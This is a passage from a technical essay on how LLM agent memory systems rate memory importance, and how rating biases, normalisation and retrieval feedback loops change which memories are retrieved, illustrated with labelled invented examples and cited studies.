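The study uses a separate prompt that could offset this by labelling each utterance as stable or temporary. Stable covers identity, long-term preferences and facts that still hold, while temporary covers plans, small talk and current emotions. An allergy should be labelled stable and an outburst temporary, whatever their importance ratings. But the agent may still need a temporary memory, such as a plan to meet at six when it is half past five.

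Some prompts mix the two standards. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes a prompt for LangMem, a memory system that extracts records from conversations. The model must prioritise "persistent or surprising information" and whatever changes how the agent should respond. Prioritising what changes the response is close to the decision standard, and prioritising persistent information favours records such as allergies and standing instructions. Surprise is a more doubtful criterion because it favours the unusual over the routine. The model also chooses at most 16 items instead of scoring each one, so it is selecting memories for storage, a task related to importance rating but not the same.

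We infer from the anchors' wording how much they change the ratings. This inference is fairly safe at the extremes, because a model that ignored the anchors wouldn't rate tidying 2 and a date 8. It is less safe for the many memories in between, where the prompt gives the model little guidance.

### Emotion as an explicit ingredient

Some developers have programmed a preference for emotion into their systems. When no model is available, the agent built by Li and colleagues uses a keyword rule that scores importance by "emotional salience". Importance has a weight of 0.4 in that agent, so a rise from 2 to 9 adds 0.28 to the retrieval score, almost as much as the 0.30 difference between no similarity and perfect similarity. The keyword rule could give that increase to "Wei was furious about the printer again", but would probably give none to "Wei's badge no longer opens the lab". An agent that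 lost its connection for an afternoon would also end up storing some importance scores from the model and some from the keyword rule, and the retrieval score would treat them the same way.

The keyword list in MOSAIC, the social-media simulation, has words for goals and achievements as well as emotions. But neither program's keywords would mark a door code as important.

Other designers deliberately add emotion to the ratings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the Smallville scheme as "valence-blind", meaning that it treats good and bad events alike. An agent that hears both criticism and praise will retrieve the two memories with the same priority if their recency, relevance and importance are equal, whereas people tend to dwell on the criticism. The proposed variant, NEVER (Negative Emotional Valence Enhances Recapitulation), therefore raises the importance score of negative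 memories when the agent stores them.

The formula does not include valence, but the model's ratings may already reflect it. If the model rates criticism 7 and praise 5, the agent has a negativity bias before a developer adds one, and NEVER would count that bias twice. A developer would have to measure the ratings first to know how large a correction would produce a human-like bias.

*PsychoAgent* (2026) puts its emotional score inside a relevance gate. It argues that semantic matching can't distinguish an event that is merely on topic from one with unresolved emotional significance. In a weighted sum, a sufficiently emotional memory can rank highly even if it has little to do with the query. The gate should prevent this by letting emotion affect only the order of memories that are already on topic, so that a quarrel doesn't displace the door code when the user needs it.

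### What models pick out without being told

Models might also prefer dramatic content because they learned this preference from human writing. The best-known evidence is in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023). In a transmission chain, one participant retells a story, the next retells that version, and the researchers count which details remain. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that human chains tend to preserve negative information over positive and social information over nonsocial.

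Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran five preregistered experiments of this kind with ChatGPT-3, using stories from earlier studies with people. The model favoured content that was negative, threat-related, social, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically counterintuitive. They suggest that such content is widespread in the training data, and warn that models could magnify material that is appealing without being informative or valuable. If importance ratings follow the same preferences, a quarrel should be rated higher than a shopping list even under a neutral prompt.

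That is a big assumption, because retelling a story is a different task from rating a memory, and the model is several generations old. Even at the time, not all the evidence showed a preference for drama. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites earlier work in which models, unlike people, strongly favoured factual information.

Newer chains gave rather different results. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated each chain 100 times. The instruction was "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", which is unusually close to asking for an importance judgement. In one study, the text was a news article about a plan to renovate three libraries, with 26 marked details, of which 8.8 survived on average. The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money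 and quantities also lasted well. Dates survived 35% of the time, and quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within a few retellings.

Another of their studies tested emotion directly, using five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to a new city. The versions contained the same facts but ranged from a flat announcement to capital letters and tears. A language model scored the emotional intensity of each text from 1 to 7 before and after the chain. The last column below, calculated from their averages, shows the drop as a share of the starting score's distance above the minimum of 1.

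| Version of the post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 retellings | Share of intensity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 | 62% |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 | 28% |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 | 88% |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 | 54% |

Emotion fell in all five versions, which is not what a simple preference for drama would produce. The two most intense posts lost more than 3 points and the others less than 1.4. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains selectively suppress strong emotion, but this overstates the result, because the calmest post had only 1.3 points to lose and lost nearly all of them, and the share of emotion lost doesn't rise steadily with intensity. With one text per level, some of the pattern may come from the wording. They also report that morally charged negative emotions faded the most, whereas ChatGPT-3 had favoured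 negative content.

Muted retellings may be compatible with dramatic ratings, because the chains measured how emotional the language was, while a rating of poignancy concerns the event. A model can remove the exclamation marks from a message about a death and still rate the death as the most important thing in it. The muted retellings do count against the idea that current models favour emotional wording itself.

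The chains did not reliably keep useful details either. An agent asked when the libraries will be finished needs the date, but the chains usually dropped it. Losing dramatic details does not necessarily leave more room for useful ones, such as door codes.

Competition between items also seems to affect a model's preferences. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a policy into one text, the arguments they expected people to find strong kept 25% of their content on average, and the weak ones kept 14%. When each argument had its own text, the gap was 4 percentage points on one issue and slightly reversed on the other. On whether a university should host a controversial speaker, the argument about physical danger kept 28% alone and 29% in competition, while the argument about the university's reputation fell from 38% to 15%. The usual importance prompt contains only one memory, so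 it resembles the test with one argument per text. A model might show more human-like preferences if it rated a batch of memories together, but nobody has shown this.

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied what 13 models treat as important across four datasets. They had the models summarise texts at set lengths and tracked which questions each summary could still answer. If even a very short summary answers a question, the model evidently gives that information high priority. The models' priorities were generally consistent across families and sizes, but correlated only weakly with people's views of what was important.

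This appears to conflict with GPT-4o's human-like memory ratings, but the tasks were very different: GPT-4o rated what would matter to a person described to it, while the summarising models selected what to keep from a document. A fairly weak correlation could also have met the one-standard-deviation criterion. Neither result establishes how closely a model's ratings would match people's across thousands of ordinary memories.

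Trienes and colleagues also found that asking a model what it considers important didn't recover the priorities visible in its summaries. A request for an importance rating is the same kind of direct question. An agent could therefore rate a memory 3 and still build a reflection around it, because writing a reflection is closer to summarising. This also means that a model's summaries can't show whether its ratings favour dramatic memories or useful ones.

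### When emotional memories deserve high ratings

Dramatic memories are often useful. A bereavement changes what a person can do for weeks, whom they want to hear from and which jokes an assistant should avoid. Under the rule above, strong emotion often signals a large gain from remembering, even when the chance of needing the memory is modest. A second paper titled *Learning What to Remember* (2026), which learns a single value for each memory from several factors, notes that emotional arousal also influences consolidation, the process that makes human memories last.

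A preference for information about threats can help a model in one job and distort its output in another. PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023) quotes a comment on Acerbi and Stubbersfield's findings that imagines a model giving daily advice to a climber. That model should give storm forecasts prominence, but one that summarises the news perhaps shouldn't exaggerate threats in the same way.

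Dramatic memories can also be useful for emotional support and social questions. One of the five kinds of unspoken need in the benchmark by Li and colleagues concerns another character's mood, and a recent quarrel can change the answer to "is she free to talk?" In Smallville, rating Maria's crush on Klaus above the pastries was useful to her, because the crush led her to invite him to the Valentine's Day party, which they both attended.

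For simulated characters, human-like salience may be the aim. If a character is supposed to behave like a person, it succeeds when it broods over an insult and forgets where the keys are. NEVER aims for exactly this, and the makers of a digital twin might too. On this view, the poignancy rating isn't miscalibrated, since it matches the purpose of the simulation.

That defence is sound, but it covers less than it seems to. People also remember undramatic things they use often, such as the door code they type every morning. Anderson and Schooler found that the availability of human memories follows how often and how recently people have used them. A character who remembered every heartbreak but forgot the opening hours of her own business wouldn't be very believable either.

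The defence also doesn't apply when the prompt is reused for a different purpose. Smallville's designers wanted characters that an observer would find believable, and "poignancy" was a sensible word for that. A developer who copies the prompt into a scheduling assistant gets the same preferences, so "the meeting has moved to room 12" is stored with a rating of 1 or 2.

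## When does a wrong rating change what is retrieved?

An assistant that rates "the meeting has moved to room 12" a 1 may still retrieve it, because recency and relevance also count. Whether it does depends on how large the error is, how the program rescales ratings, and how the competing memories score. These conditions follow from the scoring formulas, so they apply directly to agent memories. Measuring how often real memory stores meet them would require logged scores from running agents.

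### How large an error has to be

Take two memories, A and B, that deserve the same rating. A leads B by $g$ when the program adds up the other two terms, rescaled recency and rescaled relevance, with their weights. If the model rates B too high by $d$ points, B overtakes A when

$$\frac{w\,d}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}>g$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the importance term, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest ratings among the memories that the program normalises together. The left side is the amount the error adds to B's score. With a weight of 1 and ratings from 1 to 10, each point of error adds about 0.11, so it takes an error of three points to overcome a lead of 0.3.

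If the two memories deserve different importance ratings, $g$ is A's total lead under the correct ratings, including the difference in importance. If the model misrates both memories, $d$ is the difference between the two errors, so overrating both by two points does not change their order.

A reversal changes what is retrieved only if it moves a memory across the cutoff. An agent that retrieves ten memories gets the same ten whether one of them ranks third or fourth. In a large store, a small error can move a memory past many others. If 1,000 memories had scores spread evenly from 0 to 3, neighbours would be 0.003 apart, and a one-point rating error would move a memory about 37 places. Real scores are probably sparser near the top, where the cutoff usually lies, so an error there should typically move a memory fewer places.

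It also helps to know how much relevance one rating point can outweigh. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) works this out for document search, where programs add a keyword score to an embedding score. Subtracting the minimum from every score doesn't affect the order, and dividing by the range has the same effect as dividing the weight by it. Applied to the three terms of the retrieval score, with $R$ for the range of each raw term, this means that the agent ranks its memories by

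$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{recency}}}{R_{\text{recency}}}\cdot\text{recency}+\frac{\alpha_{\text{importance}}}{R_{\text{importance}}}\cdot\text{rating}+\frac{\alpha_{\text{relevance}}}{R_{\text{relevance}}}\cdot\text{cosine}$$

If the weights are equal, ratings range from 1 to 10 and cosines range from 0.2 to 0.6, one rating point changes the score as much as a cosine difference of $0.4/9\approx 0.044$. This equivalence holds for one query only, because the next query produces a different range of cosines. Setting the three weights to 1 therefore does not fix how much a rating counts.

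Suppose one memory matches the query with a cosine of 0.90, and the others have 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40. After normalisation, each of those three is 0.02 from the next, so a single rating point decides their order. Rating errors can therefore do the most damage to the choice of memories retrieved alongside an obvious best match.

### What normalisation cancels and what it magnifies

Min-max normalisation cancels a uniform stretch of the ratings as well as a uniform shift. If a model multiplies every rating by a positive number $a$ and adds $b$, both drop out:

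$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(ar_{\min}+b)}{(ar_{\max}+b)-(ar_{\min}+b)}=\frac{r_i-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

If the model halves every rating and adds 5, the agent retrieves exactly the same memories as it would with the original ratings. A developer who finds no stored rating below 5 may therefore mistakenly conclude that retrieval is broken.

Real inflation is rarely this regular. The scale stops at 10, so a model that would add three points to every rating gives a 10 to every memory that should get a 7 or more, and the agent can no longer tell those memories apart by importance. The model also returns whole numbers, so different ratings can become equal. If it halves ratings of 1 and 2 and then adds 5, it gets 5.5 and 6, which both become 6 if the model rounds up.

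Compression still does harm, because normalisation stretches the errors along with the ratings. When ratings span only 7 to 9, a one-point error moves the score by 0.5, which is half the distance between the best and the worst match to the query. That is enough to reverse the lead of 0.3 that survived a two-point error on the full scale.

In the extreme case, where all ratings in a store are equal, the importance term should drop out. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions* notes that a score with no variance can't affect the ranking. The paper leaves aside scores with almost no variance, which can cause trouble for some normalisation methods, because the search scores in its datasets varied enough. Compressed importance ratings may not vary enough. If a model accidentally rates one memory 3 and rates every other memory 2, that memory gains a full point over the others, the most an importance rating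 can add at a weight of 1.

Mesa-LLM falls back on the midpoint rating, while example code from the vendor MemoryPlugin gives every memory a 0. Both approaches add a constant to every memory's score, so they produce the same ranking.

A simulated town whose code is on Hugging Face has no such safeguard. When all ratings are equal, the program divides zero by zero, which in JavaScript gives a not-a-number value and makes every memory's total not-a-number too. The sort can't rank these totals, so it should leave the memories in the order in which the vector search returned them. The same thing happens when all the recency values are equal, which may be fairly common because the program counts only whole hours. If the agent last accessed all the candidates within the past hour, each has a recency of 1, and the importance ratings have no effect.

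The town's code also normalises over fewer memories. To retrieve three memories, it first takes the 30 closest matches to the query and then ranks those by all three terms. This keeps out a dramatic but irrelevant memory if 30 others match better. However, a high rating can't bring in a needed memory that the vector search missed, a limitation noted in a code comment. Because the code normalises ratings using the highest and lowest among the 30 candidates, the same one-point error can change the normalised rating by 0.11 for one query and 0.5 for another.

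Exact ties between total scores should be rare when recency and cosine vary continuously. Ties are more likely in Mesa-LLM, which has no relevance term and measures age in whole simulation steps. Two events from the same step with the same grade get identical scores, and if only one place is left, the program keeps the event it stored first. A one-point error in either grade would break the tie. Errors also have a larger effect there, because each point on the 1 to 5 scale is worth at least 0.25. If an agent stores one event per step and its store is full at 200 events, one extra point makes up for about 34 steps of age among the newest events.

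### An invented example: booking dinner

A user asks an assistant to "book a dinner table". The assistant has four memories and can put two of them into the prompt. The numbers are invented, and the three weights are equal.

| Memory | Recency | Rating | Cosine | Recency, rescaled | Importance, rescaled | Relevance, rescaled | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is allergic to sesame | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 1.22 |
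| The user's engagement has been broken off | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| The user likes window tables | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| The user ordered a toothbrush | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The assistant retrieves the memories about the engagement and the window tables but misses the one about the sesame allergy, even though it is the closest match to the query. The assistant may then book a window table at a restaurant where every dish contains sesame.

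A rating of 9 for the allergy raises its score to 1.89, which is enough for second place. By the reversal condition, the smallest correction that would work is four points, because the allergy trails the window tables by 0.44 and each point adds 0.11. That means a rating of 7, which gives the allergy 1.667 against 1.661 for the window tables. Correcting the rating by only three points would not have changed what this query retrieved.

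Correcting the engagement's rating instead has little effect, even though a 10 for a dinner booking looks like the obvious mistake. If the rating falls from 10 to 4, the engagement is still the highest-rated memory, so normalisation still gives it an importance of 1 and its score stays at 2.10. Even at 3, level with the allergy, it stays first. The allergy is retrieved only when the engagement's rating drops to 2. The simple condition fails here because changing the highest rating changes the range used to normalise every memory's rating.

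Without the importance term, the allergy memory would still not be retrieved. The scores become 1.55 for the window tables, 1.10 for the engagement and 1.00 each for the allergy and the toothbrush. The assistant hasn't used the allergy memory for some time, so it has the lowest recency, which cancels its advantage in relevance. The low rating is therefore only part of the problem in this case. Ranking by cosine alone would put the allergy first.

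With the disputed code weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, the allergy memory is retrieved despite its wrong rating. The engagement scores 3.80, the allergy 3.44, the window tables 2.87 and the toothbrush 0.50. Importance has twice its former weight, but relevance has three times as much and recency only half. The allergy would be retrieved even with a rating of 1. The same error can therefore change what is retrieved under one version of the Generative Agents score but not under another.

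Deleting the engagement memory also gets the allergy into the prompt, mainly because the allergy was third and the deletion frees a place. But the deletion also changes the remaining scores, because the ratings now run from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 10. The allergy's rescaled importance rises from 0.22 to 1, and its score rises from 1.22 to 2.00. The window tables' score rises less, from 1.66 to 2.05, so their lead shrinks from 0.44 to 0.05. If the allergy had been rated 4, the deletion would have moved it ahead of the window tables. They would lead by 1.66 to 1.33 with the engagement in the store, but the allergy would lead by 2.00 to 1.88 without it.

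Decision theorists call this rank reversal and study it in multi-criteria decision analysis, where people choose between options such as suppliers by combining scores on several criteria. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) lists several types, including the one relevant here, in which adding or removing an irrelevant option changes the order of the others. It cites a school of thought, going back to Wang and Triantaphyllou, which holds that a reliable method should not produce such reversals. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, traces reversals of this kind in a supplier-selection example to the normalisation step.

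One extreme rating can therefore change the order of memories that have nothing to do with it. A user's mention of a break-up shouldn't affect whether their sesame allergy outranks a seating preference. Early on, when a store holds only everyday memories, its ratings may range from 1 to 3, so each point is worth 0.5. Once a memory is rated 10, each point is worth 0.11, and the order of the everyday memories depends much more on recency and relevance.

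If the program uses fixed bounds and always calculates $(r-1)/9$, a memory's rescaled importance depends only on its own rating, and one point is always worth 0.11. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions* describes a version that uses the lowest possible score as the minimum but keeps the highest observed score as the maximum. When ratings span 7 to 9, a point is then worth $1/(9-1)=0.125$ instead of 0.5. In this version, raising every rating by the same amount no longer cancels out completely. It widens the gap between the lowest possible score and the highest observed one, so differences in importance count for less.

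### Scores without normalisation

Many programs don't use min-max normalisation. A common alternative is to divide the rating by 10 and add it to the raw recency and cosine similarity. Each rating point always adds 0.1 times the importance weight to the score.

Inflating every rating equally still does not change the ranking. If every rating rises by two points, every memory gains 0.2 and the order stays the same, as it would with any sum. Without min-max normalisation, however, a change in spread no longer cancels out. A model that uses only the ratings from 4 to 6 can separate two memories by at most 0.2, compared with 0.9 for a model that uses the whole scale. Compression therefore weakens the importance term in these programs, whereas under min-max normalisation it amplifies the noise.

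When a system multiplies importance by another factor instead of adding the two, raising every importance rating by the same amount can change how memories rank. MOSAIC, the social-media simulation that scores importance by keywords, multiplies importance by a decay factor. A memory with an importance of 0.5 and a decay factor of 0.9 scores 0.45, and one with an importance of 0.8 and a decay factor of 0.6 scores 0.48. Adding 0.2 to both importances changes the scores to 0.63 and 0.60, which reverses their order.

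Dividing by 10 has no effect if the program normalises afterwards. MemoryPlugin's example code does both, and the second step cancels the first.

LangChain divides the rating by 10 and multiplies it by a default weight of 0.15, so each point is worth 0.015. The small weight is meant to reduce the influence of importance relative to similarity and time, according to a comment in the code. According to Supermodel's copy of the scoring function, *_get_combined_score()*, LangChain adds this number to recency and relevance without rescaling any of them. By default, recency falls by 1% for every hour since the last access. For a memory that was just accessed, one rating point therefore changes the score by as much as about an hour and a half without access, and the largest possible error, a 1 instead of a 10, changes it by as much as about 14 hours.

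In Supermodel's *time_weighted_retriever.py*, an importance rating affects retrieval only if the developer adds importance to the list of extra scores, which is empty by default. A developer who keeps that default can pay for a model call to rate every memory without any of the ratings affecting what is retrieved.

A published version of LangChain's code also scales ratings inconsistently, which distorts retrieval more than any plausible misjudgement by the model. When a developer adds memories one at a time, the program scales each rating as described. When the developer adds several at once, it stores the raw number from 1 to 10, so each point is worth 1.0 instead of 0.015. If a store contains both kinds and the retriever includes importance, a raw rating of 2 adds 2.0 to the score of a trip to the shops, while a scaled rating of 10 adds 0.15 to the score of a break-up. The shopping trip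 will nearly always rank higher.

Failures to read the model's answer can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If the single-memory method finds no number in the answer, it sets importance to 0, below the rating for the most mundane memories. In the same case, the town on Hugging Face assumes a 5 on its scale from 0 to 9, which probably puts the memory above most everyday events.

The dinner example shows how much the choice of program matters. Every row uses the same memories and ratings. The last column gives the lowest whole-number rating that would put the allergy in the top two.

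| Scoring rule | Value of one rating point | Top two memories | Rating the allergy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, equal weights | 0.11 | Engagement, window tables | 7 |
| Min-max, weights 0.5, 3 and 2 | 0.22 | Engagement, allergy | Any |
| Rating divided by 10, raw sum | 0.10 | Engagement, window tables | 6 |
| LangChain, memories added singly | 0.015 | Window tables, engagement | None is enough |
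| LangChain, memories added together | 1.00 | Engagement, allergy | 3 |

A small weight on the importance rating limits the effect of bad ratings, but it also makes good ratings nearly useless. Under LangChain's normal rule, the allergy scores 1.145 and comes last, behind the toothbrush. Even a rating of 10 would raise it only to 1.25, still below the engagement's 1.35. The faulty rule ranks almost entirely by rating, and it retrieves the allergy only because the allergy's 3 happens to be the second-highest rating in the store. If the allergy were rated 2, the rule would retrieve the window tables instead.

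Importance can affect a memory's score more than relevance does even when its weight is smaller, because the effect also depends on how widely each value varies. heartbit-core, a library for building agents, gives importance a default weight of 0.25 and relevance 0.3, with the rest going to recency and memory strength. agent-io, a similar library, uses 0.25 for importance and 0.4 for similarity. Suppose a program with either set of weights rates importance from 0 to 1 and uses raw cosine similarities for relevance, which span only 0.4 in the dinner example. The largest possible difference in relevance would then change the score by 0.12 or 0.16, while the largest difference in importance would change it by 0.25.

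The weight of the rating relative to similarity can also change during a simulation. In *Simulating Public Administration Crisis*, Xiao, Yin and Shan (2023) simulated an island town with a polluted water supply. Its agents score a memory by adding the negative distance between its vector and the query's to the rating, from 1 to 10, times a constant $\beta$. (The text describes the distance as negative, but the printed formula omits the minus sign.) Before measuring the distance, the program multiplies each vector by its time in seconds and another constant. If the clock starts at zero, vectors on the tenth day are about ten times as long as on the first, and so are the distances between equally different texts of about the same age. Because $\beta$ is fixed, a rating error large enough to reverse the order of two memories on the first day could be too small to matter by the tenth.

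### Thresholds

Normalisation does not help when a program compares the ratings with a fixed number. In Smallville, for example, an agent reflects once the ratings of recent events add up to 150. If ratings are uniformly inflated so that the average rises from 3 to 6, the ranking does not change, but the agent reflects after about 25 events instead of 50.

Park and colleagues report two or three reflections a day, which implies roughly 300 to 450 rating points a day. An agent could reach that total with 100 to 150 events rated 3 on average, or with half as many rated 6 on average. The reported frequency therefore can't show whether the ratings were inflated.

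More frequent reflection eventually affects retrieval because it adds more records to the memory store. In each reflection, the Smallville program gives the model the 100 most recent records and asks for three questions. For each question, it then retrieves memories and asks for five insights, so one reflection adds 15 records if the model supplies them all. Over 100 events, an agent with an average rating of 3 adds about 30 records this way, and one with an average of 6 adds about 60. The second agent also draws on each event in about four rounds of reflection instead of two. The added records can take places in the prompt that would otherwise go to ordinary observations. It is unclear whether this makes the agent worse, since agents with reflections were more believable than those without in the original evaluation.

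In the town on Hugging Face, the average rating can determine whether the agent ever reflects. The program triggers a reflection when the ratings since the last one total more than 500, but it counts only the latest 100 memories. At an average of 6, the agent reaches this threshold after 84 memories. At an average of 5 or less, it never reflects, because 100 memories total at most 500.

LangChain has no reflection threshold unless the developer sets one. The program adds up scaled ratings, so at an average rating of 3, each memory contributes 0.045. If the developer copied the paper's threshold of 150, the agent would need more than 3,300 memories before it reflected. The batch method instead adds the highest raw rating in the batch, so a batch whose highest rating is 8 would count for as much as about 178 of those memories added one at a time.

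A wrong rating has the most lasting effect when a threshold decides which memories are stored. If an agent saved only memories rated at least 5, it would discard the sesame allergy, rated 3, and no later query could retrieve it. Recency and relevance can't make up for the low rating, because the threshold applies only to the rating. Raising the rating by two points would be enough to keep the allergy, whereas it needed four in the ranking. If inflation added three points to every rating, the agent would also keep the allergy, along with everything else that would otherwise be rated 2 or more. If the agent instead kept its 200 highest-rated memories, a uniform shift would again make no difference, except where it created ties at the top of the scale.

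Nowledge's *Memory decay*, the documentation of a memory product, describes a softer rule. A memory's decay score falls when the user doesn't access it, but never below a floor that depends on its importance level. The floor is meant to protect facts that stay valuable through months without use. An allergy is such a fact, and with too low an importance level it would get less of this protection but would not vanish. According to the documentation, the floor is modest and does not override relevance to the query.

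## Why does an agent keep returning to the same memories?

An overrated memory can make its own next retrieval more likely, because each retrieval changes the memory store. The program resets the retrieved memory's recency, and what the agent then does often becomes a new memory on the same subject. A wrong rating can therefore do more harm than it would if retrieval left the store unchanged. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a general form of this loop, in which an agent's decisions determine what it stores, what it stores shapes its later decisions, and one bad record can cause trouble for many steps.

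Almost all the experiments on this loop used agents without importance ratings. These experiments show that parts of the loop exist, but not that ratings start it.

### A fixed rating and a clock that restarts

In Smallville, a break-up rated 10 for importance keeps that rating for as long as the memory store exists. The recency score should offset this by falling over time, but it is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour since the memory was last retrieved, not since it was created. A memory that hasn't been retrieved for a week scores about 0.43, while one retrieved an hour ago scores 0.995, however old it is.

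In a program that divides ratings by 10 and adds the raw values, that difference is worth more than five rating points. Under min-max normalisation, a reset can be worth as much as the whole rating scale, even if the agent last retrieved all its memories within two days of each other.

Anderson and Schooler's finding that recent use predicts future need is a good argument for resetting the clock when a memory is retrieved. But what came up again in their data depended on outside events, such as which words the newspaper printed, whereas what an agent retrieves depends on the program's own ranking. The clock also restarts whether or not the memory was useful.

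This invented example shows how importance ratings and recency work together. An assistant gets one question a day about its user's calendar and can retrieve only one memory to answer it. It stored two memories at the same moment, one that the user quarrelled with her sister and one that she takes no meetings before ten. Both deserve an importance rating of 3, but the model gave the quarrel an 8. The cosine similarity with each day's question is 0.40 for the quarrel and 0.55 for the meeting preference. Each memory's retrieval score is its rating divided by 10, plus its raw recency and cosine similarity.

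| Day | Recency of quarrel | Recency of preference | Score of quarrel | Score of preference | Score of quarrel with its rating corrected that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.09 | 1.74 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 2.09 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 2.09 | 1.28 | 1.59 |

The quarrel ranks first every day, and its lead grows from 0.35 to 0.81 because only the preference loses recency. If a developer corrects the rating on day 1 or 2, the preference ranks first. From day 3, the quarrel's lead in recency is large enough to keep it first even with the correct rating, and it stays first as the preference's recency falls further.

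The rating error only determines which memory ranks first initially. A memory that ranked first for another reason, such as a chance match with an early query, could stay there in the same way. So repeated retrieval of the same memories in an agent's logs wouldn't prove that its importance ratings were wrong.

### What would break the loop

A query unrelated to the quarrel could break the loop, but this gets harder with time. On day 1, the preference's cosine similarity to the query must be more than 0.50 higher than the quarrel's. By day 7, the difference must be 0.96, which is larger than real embeddings are likely to produce.

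Suppose the program retrieves the preference on day 7 anyway, perhaps because the user asks it to search for her meeting rules. That resets the time since the preference was last retrieved, but on day 8 the quarrel is ahead again, with a score of 1.99 to the preference's 1.74. If the developer has also corrected the rating, the preference stays ahead, with 1.74 to the quarrel's 1.49. By that stage, the correction would not be enough without the retrieval either.

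If recency decayed from creation, the two memories would always have equal recency. The quarrel would still score higher on day 7, but only by 0.35, as on day 1, and correcting its rating would work at any time. However, a fact the assistant uses every morning would lose recency as fast as one it never needs. The two decay rates in *Towards the "Digital Me"* are a compromise between decay from creation and decay from last retrieval.

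A diversity rule helps with a different part of the problem. One common version, maximal marginal relevance, fills the prompt one item at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those already chosen. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use it in one of the systems they compare, choosing at each step the item $s$ with the highest

$$0.7\cdot\text{rel}(s)-0.3\cdot\max_{s'\in S}\text{sim}(s,s')$$

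where $S$ is the set of items already chosen. This stops five near-copies of the quarrel from filling one prompt. It does nothing to stop the quarrel from coming first every day, because each new query starts with an empty set. A rule against that would have to penalise memories for having been retrieved recently, which is the opposite of what the recency term does.

### From one memory to many

An agent may well accumulate near-copies of a memory because it writes new memories about what it retrieves. If the assistant retrieves the memory of the user's quarrel with her sister, it may ask how things are between them. Her answer becomes a new observation, which a model given the poignancy prompt will probably also rate high.

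Reflection can add more records on the same theme, because the agents in Smallville also draw new reflections from earlier ones. In an example from Park and colleagues, the reflection that Klaus Mueller enjoys reading a book on gentrification helps support a new reflection, that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The new record has its own importance rating, and its recency is counted from when it was created. Lowering the original memory's rating wouldn't change any of the reflections that came from it.

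Reflection can also help an agent break a habit. Asked to name someone to spend an hour with, Klaus picked Wolfgang when he had only observations. Wolfgang was the dorm neighbour he met most often but hardly knew. With reflections, Klaus picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of safety risks in agents with memory, notes that a Generative Agents memory returned mostly verbatim observations, and reflections less often. If that is typical, the reflection loop is weaker than the design suggests. But reflections can contribute to the loop without making up most of what is retrieved, and the result comes from a single implementation.

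Wang and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. They studied agents that save lessons from past tasks, such as rules, summaries and skills, which are similar to reflections. They describe a process called error reproduction, in which a faulty lesson shapes how the agent carries out a task, the record of that task goes into the store, and the model derives the same faulty lesson from the record. Deleting the original lesson doesn't end this, because the records it influenced remain.

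In the main test of persistence, the agent wrote guidance for each task and either stored it for reuse or threw it away. Success rates on new tasks were higher in all four settings when the agent threw the guidance away than when it stored it. With Llama-4-Scout, success rose from 26.7% to 54.7% on household tasks in a text world and from 34.0% to 46.3% on online shopping. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it rose from 92.7% to 96.0% on the household tasks and from 47.3% to 54.0% on shopping.

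So stored conclusions can do damage, but this comparison can't show whether old errors led to new ones or the agent just kept reading the same bad rule. Wang and colleagues also traced the records each lesson came from. Lessons were more often harmful, by up to 55 percentage points, when the agent had produced those records with a harmful lesson in its prompt. They counted a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't, so difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. They don't claim a causal effect.

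Storing conclusions isn't always a mistake, either. An agent that relied on stored lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping tasks when GPT-5.5 screened each lesson before storage. None of these agents used importance ratings.

### Agents that copy what they retrieve

A retrieved memory can lead to new ones only if it affects what the agent does. Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) with three agents running mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one predicts a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each retrieves past tasks similar to the current one and uses them as worked examples.

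Researchers have reported that when a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's new output tends to resemble the old output, a pattern they call experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the memory shaped the output, since a model would probably give similar answers to similar tasks even without a memory.

A second, more convincing comparison kept the driving agent's retrieved examples the same but replaced its stored answers with the correct ones. The agent did better immediately. When the uncorrected agent stored all its work, or all the work a language model approved, the gap between it and the corrected version grew over the run. We would expect this if stored errors lead to new errors, which are then stored too.

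The choice of what to store made a large difference to two of the three agents. All runs began with the same small set of examples. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| What the agent adds to its store | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
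| Work that matches the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

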